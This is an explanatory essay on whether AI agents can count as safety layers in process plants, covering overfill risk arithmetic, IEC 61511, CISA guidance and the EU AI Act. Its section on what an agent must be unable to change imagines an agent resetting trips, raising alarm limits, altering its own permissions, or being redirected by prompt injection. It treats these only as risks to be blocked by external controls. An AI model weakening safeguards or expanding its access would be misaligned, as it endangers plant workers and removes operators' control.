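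Suppose that about once in 10 years, someone sends a petrol delivery to the wrong storage tank. The operator fails to respond correctly to one in 10 high-level alarms. A separate automatic trip, with its own level switch and valve, fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows at a rate of

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. If the company will accept one overflow in 100,000 years, it needs another tenfold reduction. These figures are illustrative.

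The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield in England for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the alarms that depended on it never sounded, and the separate high-level switch also failed. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, explain that a company can't count a gauge's alarm as protection against a failure of the same gauge. If the gauge in the example sticks once in 10 years, only the trip can prevent an overflow, so the tank overflows once in 1,000 years.

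After the explosion, investigators recommended automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge (draft paper from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, 2008).

### How much credit an operator gets

HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in 10, even with a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a failure rate of one in 100 may be achievable. A company that claims a failure rate better than one in 10 must treat the whole alarm system, including the operator, as safety-related. The alarm should then be independent of the process control system and stay visible while active, and the response should be "simple, obvious and invariant". The company should also state and verify the operator's workload.

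Some fuel sites claimed much higher human reliability. Chambers and Pearson describe analyses that assumed one human error in 1,000, a rate that HSE's specialists consider very low without strong evidence. One engineer did not know where the company's error rates came from, only that the company had always used them.

The operator also needs enough time. Teaching material from Purdue University suggests about 20 minutes between the alarm and the hazard, and lets a company count the operator as a protection layer only once. The heated vessel's high-level alarm sounds three and a half minutes before the trip, so the operator's response would probably not count.

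Unlike a simple trip, a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) calls human response a potentially great safeguard for this reason. An agent might be able to do the same in less time, but it would also need trustworthy readings.

### An agent and an operator who share a sensor

Suppose the company with the petrol tank installs an agent that can stop the delivery when the level gets too high, and the agent also fails one time in 10. If the agent reads the same gauge as the operator and closes the same valve, one equipment fault can make both fail. Multiplying by another 0.1 could then lead the company to conclude wrongly that it has met its target.

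*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* gives an example in which hardware alone contributes 0.045 to an alarm layer's probability of failure when the alarm runs on the ordinary control system. If the total is 0.1, the operator must fail in about 5.8% of the cases in which the hardware works. If the agent is equally fallible and shares all the hardware, the probability that both fail is

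0.045 + 0.955 × 0.058² ≈ 0.048

which is nearly five times the 0.01 that the company assumed.

| Case | Chance that operator and any agent fail | Overflow frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong delivery, operator only | 0.1 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Wrong delivery, agent assumed independent | 0.01 | Once in 100,000 years |
| Wrong delivery, agent shares the hardware | 0.048 | Once in 21,000 years |
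| Stuck gauge, with or without an agent that relies on it | 1 | Once in 1,000 years |

In the third case, the agent roughly halves the overflow frequency, which is useful but far short of a tenfold reduction. This estimate also assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the agent's. An operator who expects the agent to stop the delivery may watch the level less closely, and people often accept an automated system's wrong diagnosis.

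The same problem arises with any shared information. At Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open, and an agent that relied on this signal would have started from the same false information as the operators. A software validator that uses the same readings isn't an independent layer either.

An agent could catch a stuck gauge by comparing it with other measurements, for example if 200 cubic metres of petrol have entered a tank and the gauge reading hasn't changed. The flow meter must be working, and the agent must know which tank is receiving the delivery. In the example, the wrong delivery might defeat the check. A conventional program could make the same comparison and would be easier to test.

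### What credit an agent could earn

IEC 61511, the process industry's main standard for safety instrumented systems, also limits how much risk reduction a company can credit to its ordinary control system. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the limit for a layer in that system is a factor of 10. A company that wants more credit has to design and manage the layer as a safety system.

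The standard also allows at most two such layers for one sequence of events, or one if the control system's own failure started it. An agent would therefore count toward the same limit as the existing control loops and alarms. Adding a second controller on hot standby doesn't create another layer.

An agent would have to work at least nine times out of 10 to be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10. A plant would need 29 successes in a row to show this with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. The tests would have to represent the real hazard, and the agent would have to stay the same afterwards. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, the best combinations of agent and validator prevented only 72% of plant stops. Alhazmi's agents did better, but a company could get much of that protection by leaving the override loops on.

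Language models also can't easily provide an invariant response. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input doesn't always produce the same output. A plant could reduce the randomness, but a new version of the model might still behave differently and would need new tests.

An agent can also start an accident sequence. Under IEC 61511, a company can't claim that an ordinary control function fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Chambers and Pearson stress that this limit covers the whole function, including its sensor, logic and valve. If an agent changes the function's setpoint, the agent's dangerous failures should presumably count towards the same limit.

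As a rough comparison, Alhazmi's agents caused one trip in the 60 episodes that needed no action. That is one in about 2,850 simulated hours, or 35 times the rate in the standard. A single trip is weak evidence, and every episode contained a disturbance, whereas a real plant runs without one for much of the time. The comparison still shows how reliable an agent on continuous duty would have to be.

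The frequency of accidents caused by a trip failing is proportional to how often the plant needs the trip, so an agent that doubles or halves that need does the same to the accidents. A company can therefore benefit from a good agent without counting it as a protection layer. It could measure how often upsets occur with the agent running and use that frequency in its analysis, within the limit set by the standard. This is probably a more realistic way for today's agents to improve safety, because the trip still works if the agent fails.

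### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies have begun to address AI in functional safety, the branch of engineering that covers trips and similar systems. IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, advises against using AI for fault correction above the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. That advice dates from the 2010 edition, long before current language models.

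ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that can only affect one indirectly and AI that is isolated well enough to have no effect. A supervisory agent that changes setpoints would usually belong in the middle group, because a bad setpoint can make the trips act more often. The report also classifies AI technology by whether existing safety methods are adequate for it, additional methods could make up the difference, or no adequate methods are known. Large language models currently seem closest to the last class.

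The technical report contains no requirements that a plant could certify an agent against, but a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to supply them. CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial plants, and that international AI standards are mostly suited to office and business systems. The three European technical documents they list are about securing AI against attack, not about proving that AI will perform a safety function such as stopping a tank from overflowing.

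### What an agent must be unable to change

An agent shouldn't be able to weaken the other layers of protection, whatever credit it earns. It shouldn't be able to change a trip limit or reset a trip, because the trip exists partly to stop the agent's mistakes. It also shouldn't be able to bypass a safeguard. Maintenance staff sometimes have good reasons for a temporary bypass, but a person who can check the equipment should authorise it and make sure someone removes it.

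Alarm limits need the same protection. If an agent told to reduce alarms raises the heated vessel's high-level limit from 66 to 71 kmol, fewer alarms will sound, but the operator will have only 36 seconds to respond. An agent can usefully propose better limits for engineers to review.

The agent must also be unable to change its own permissions, or it could remove all the other restrictions. These restrictions must be enforced outside the agent. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate AI to bypass safety measures, for example through prompt injection, in which text hidden in the agent's input acts as an instruction. Telling the model never to interfere with a trip is therefore a weak safeguard. The safety system should reject all commands from the agent's account and network, whatever reason the agent gives.

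CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to the network. This works for an AI that only gives advice, but an agent that changes setpoints needs some access, which the plant can restrict to a short list of setpoints and ranges. The agencies also want logs to identify AI separately from people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell which of them made a change.

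These limits should apply to any AI tool used in the plant, not just the official agent. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, write that engineers and operators are already experimenting with AI tools, often without clear rules from their companies. An assistant with permission to edit control logic could do as much damage as a supervisory agent.

### The guidance from CISA and its partners

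The agencies' guidance, published on 3 December 2025, is the most direct official advice on AI in plant control, but it is voluntary. It states that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety. Where AI changes control logic, it recommends that plants use safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to create points where a person has to intervene. Advice from more passive AI systems can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes.

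According to the guidance, predictive models typically run near the equipment and language models in business networks, where they may work on exported plant data. Emerson's alarm summariser and the supervisory agents in the simulations work much closer to the process than that.

The guidance advises against using language models for safety decisions, partly because they tend to invent plausible but false information, but it doesn't define a safety decision. Deciding whether to shut down a reactor clearly is one, choosing a setpoint to save steam probably isn't, and cutting the feed to avoid a trip falls in between. A practical test would be whether the company's layer-of-protection analysis relies on the agent to make the decision correctly.

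The agencies want plants to set performance and safety thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. Plants' safety and incident procedures should cover the AI's possible failures and explain how to bypass or replace it. Contracts with suppliers should specify when AI features can be disabled and give the plant control over disabling them.

The guidance recognises overload and tells plants to compare false alerts with the number of real events. In its fictional example about generator maintenance, false alarms must be rare and give enough context for someone to act. But the guidance sets no limit on how many alerts or approval requests one person may receive.

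### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. AI in a plant can fall into this category in two main ways. First, it can be a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs an independent assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in refineries. Second, it can be a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, which includes supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not listed as critical infrastructure in their own right.

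*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation doesn't count as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does, whatever its purpose.

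Evonik's energy adviser would probably be exempt, because an operator decides whether to follow its recommendations. An agent that responds to dangerous pressure would probably be a safety component. A production agent that changes setpoints by itself is harder to classify. Its supplier could argue that the independent trips keep its mistakes from endangering anyone, but trips sometimes fail, and the argument is much weaker if the plant's own analysis lists a bad setpoint from the agent as a possible cause of an explosion. Even then, the agent would be high-risk only if it fell under one of the listed product laws or infrastructure uses.

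The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by product laws, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

AI in machinery, which can include pumps and compressors, is now regulated separately. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

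Agents on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new units of the same type, so a plant could buy an older, unchanged design in 2030 without triggering the high-risk rules. Replacing an agent's language model might well count as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't settle this. The Seveso III Directive, a separate EU law, still requires hazardous sites to prevent major accidents, whether or not they use AI.

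### Article 14 and the operator's workload

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The 2026 amendments left it unchanged. The person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
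- ignore or reverse its output; and
- stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every action in a plant. A supervisory agent could therefore change setpoints by itself and still comply, provided that the operator could understand and stop it.

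Neither article limits the number of messages. A company could appoint a trained operator, provide a stop button and still send that operator 12 approval requests during an alarm flood. A regulator might reasonably find such oversight ineffective, since Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Commission has to publish guidelines on these requirements and could include that interpretation in them. As written, though, the Act leaves each company to decide how much one person can supervise.

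The older alarm rules are more specific than the rules on AI. HSE expects alarm systems to allow for human limits, and the industry guides set numerical targets, although these targets don't cover an AI agent's approval requests.

Overload also undermines the plant's risk calculation. The petrol-tank example assumed that the operator would handle nine out of 10 high-level alarms correctly. If agent messages cause the operator to miss half of them, the frequency of an overflow after a wrong delivery rises from once in 10,000 years to once in 2,000. The company might still formally satisfy Article 14 and follow most of the CISA guidance.

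The best existing remedy is the requirement to state and verify the operator's workload, but HSE describes it only for safety-related alarm systems. Plants could apply it to every alarm credited in a layer-of-protection analysis and count agent messages as part of the workload. A company that added an agent would then have to show that the operator could still respond in time during a severe upset, or stop claiming credit for the operator's response and install another independent safeguard.
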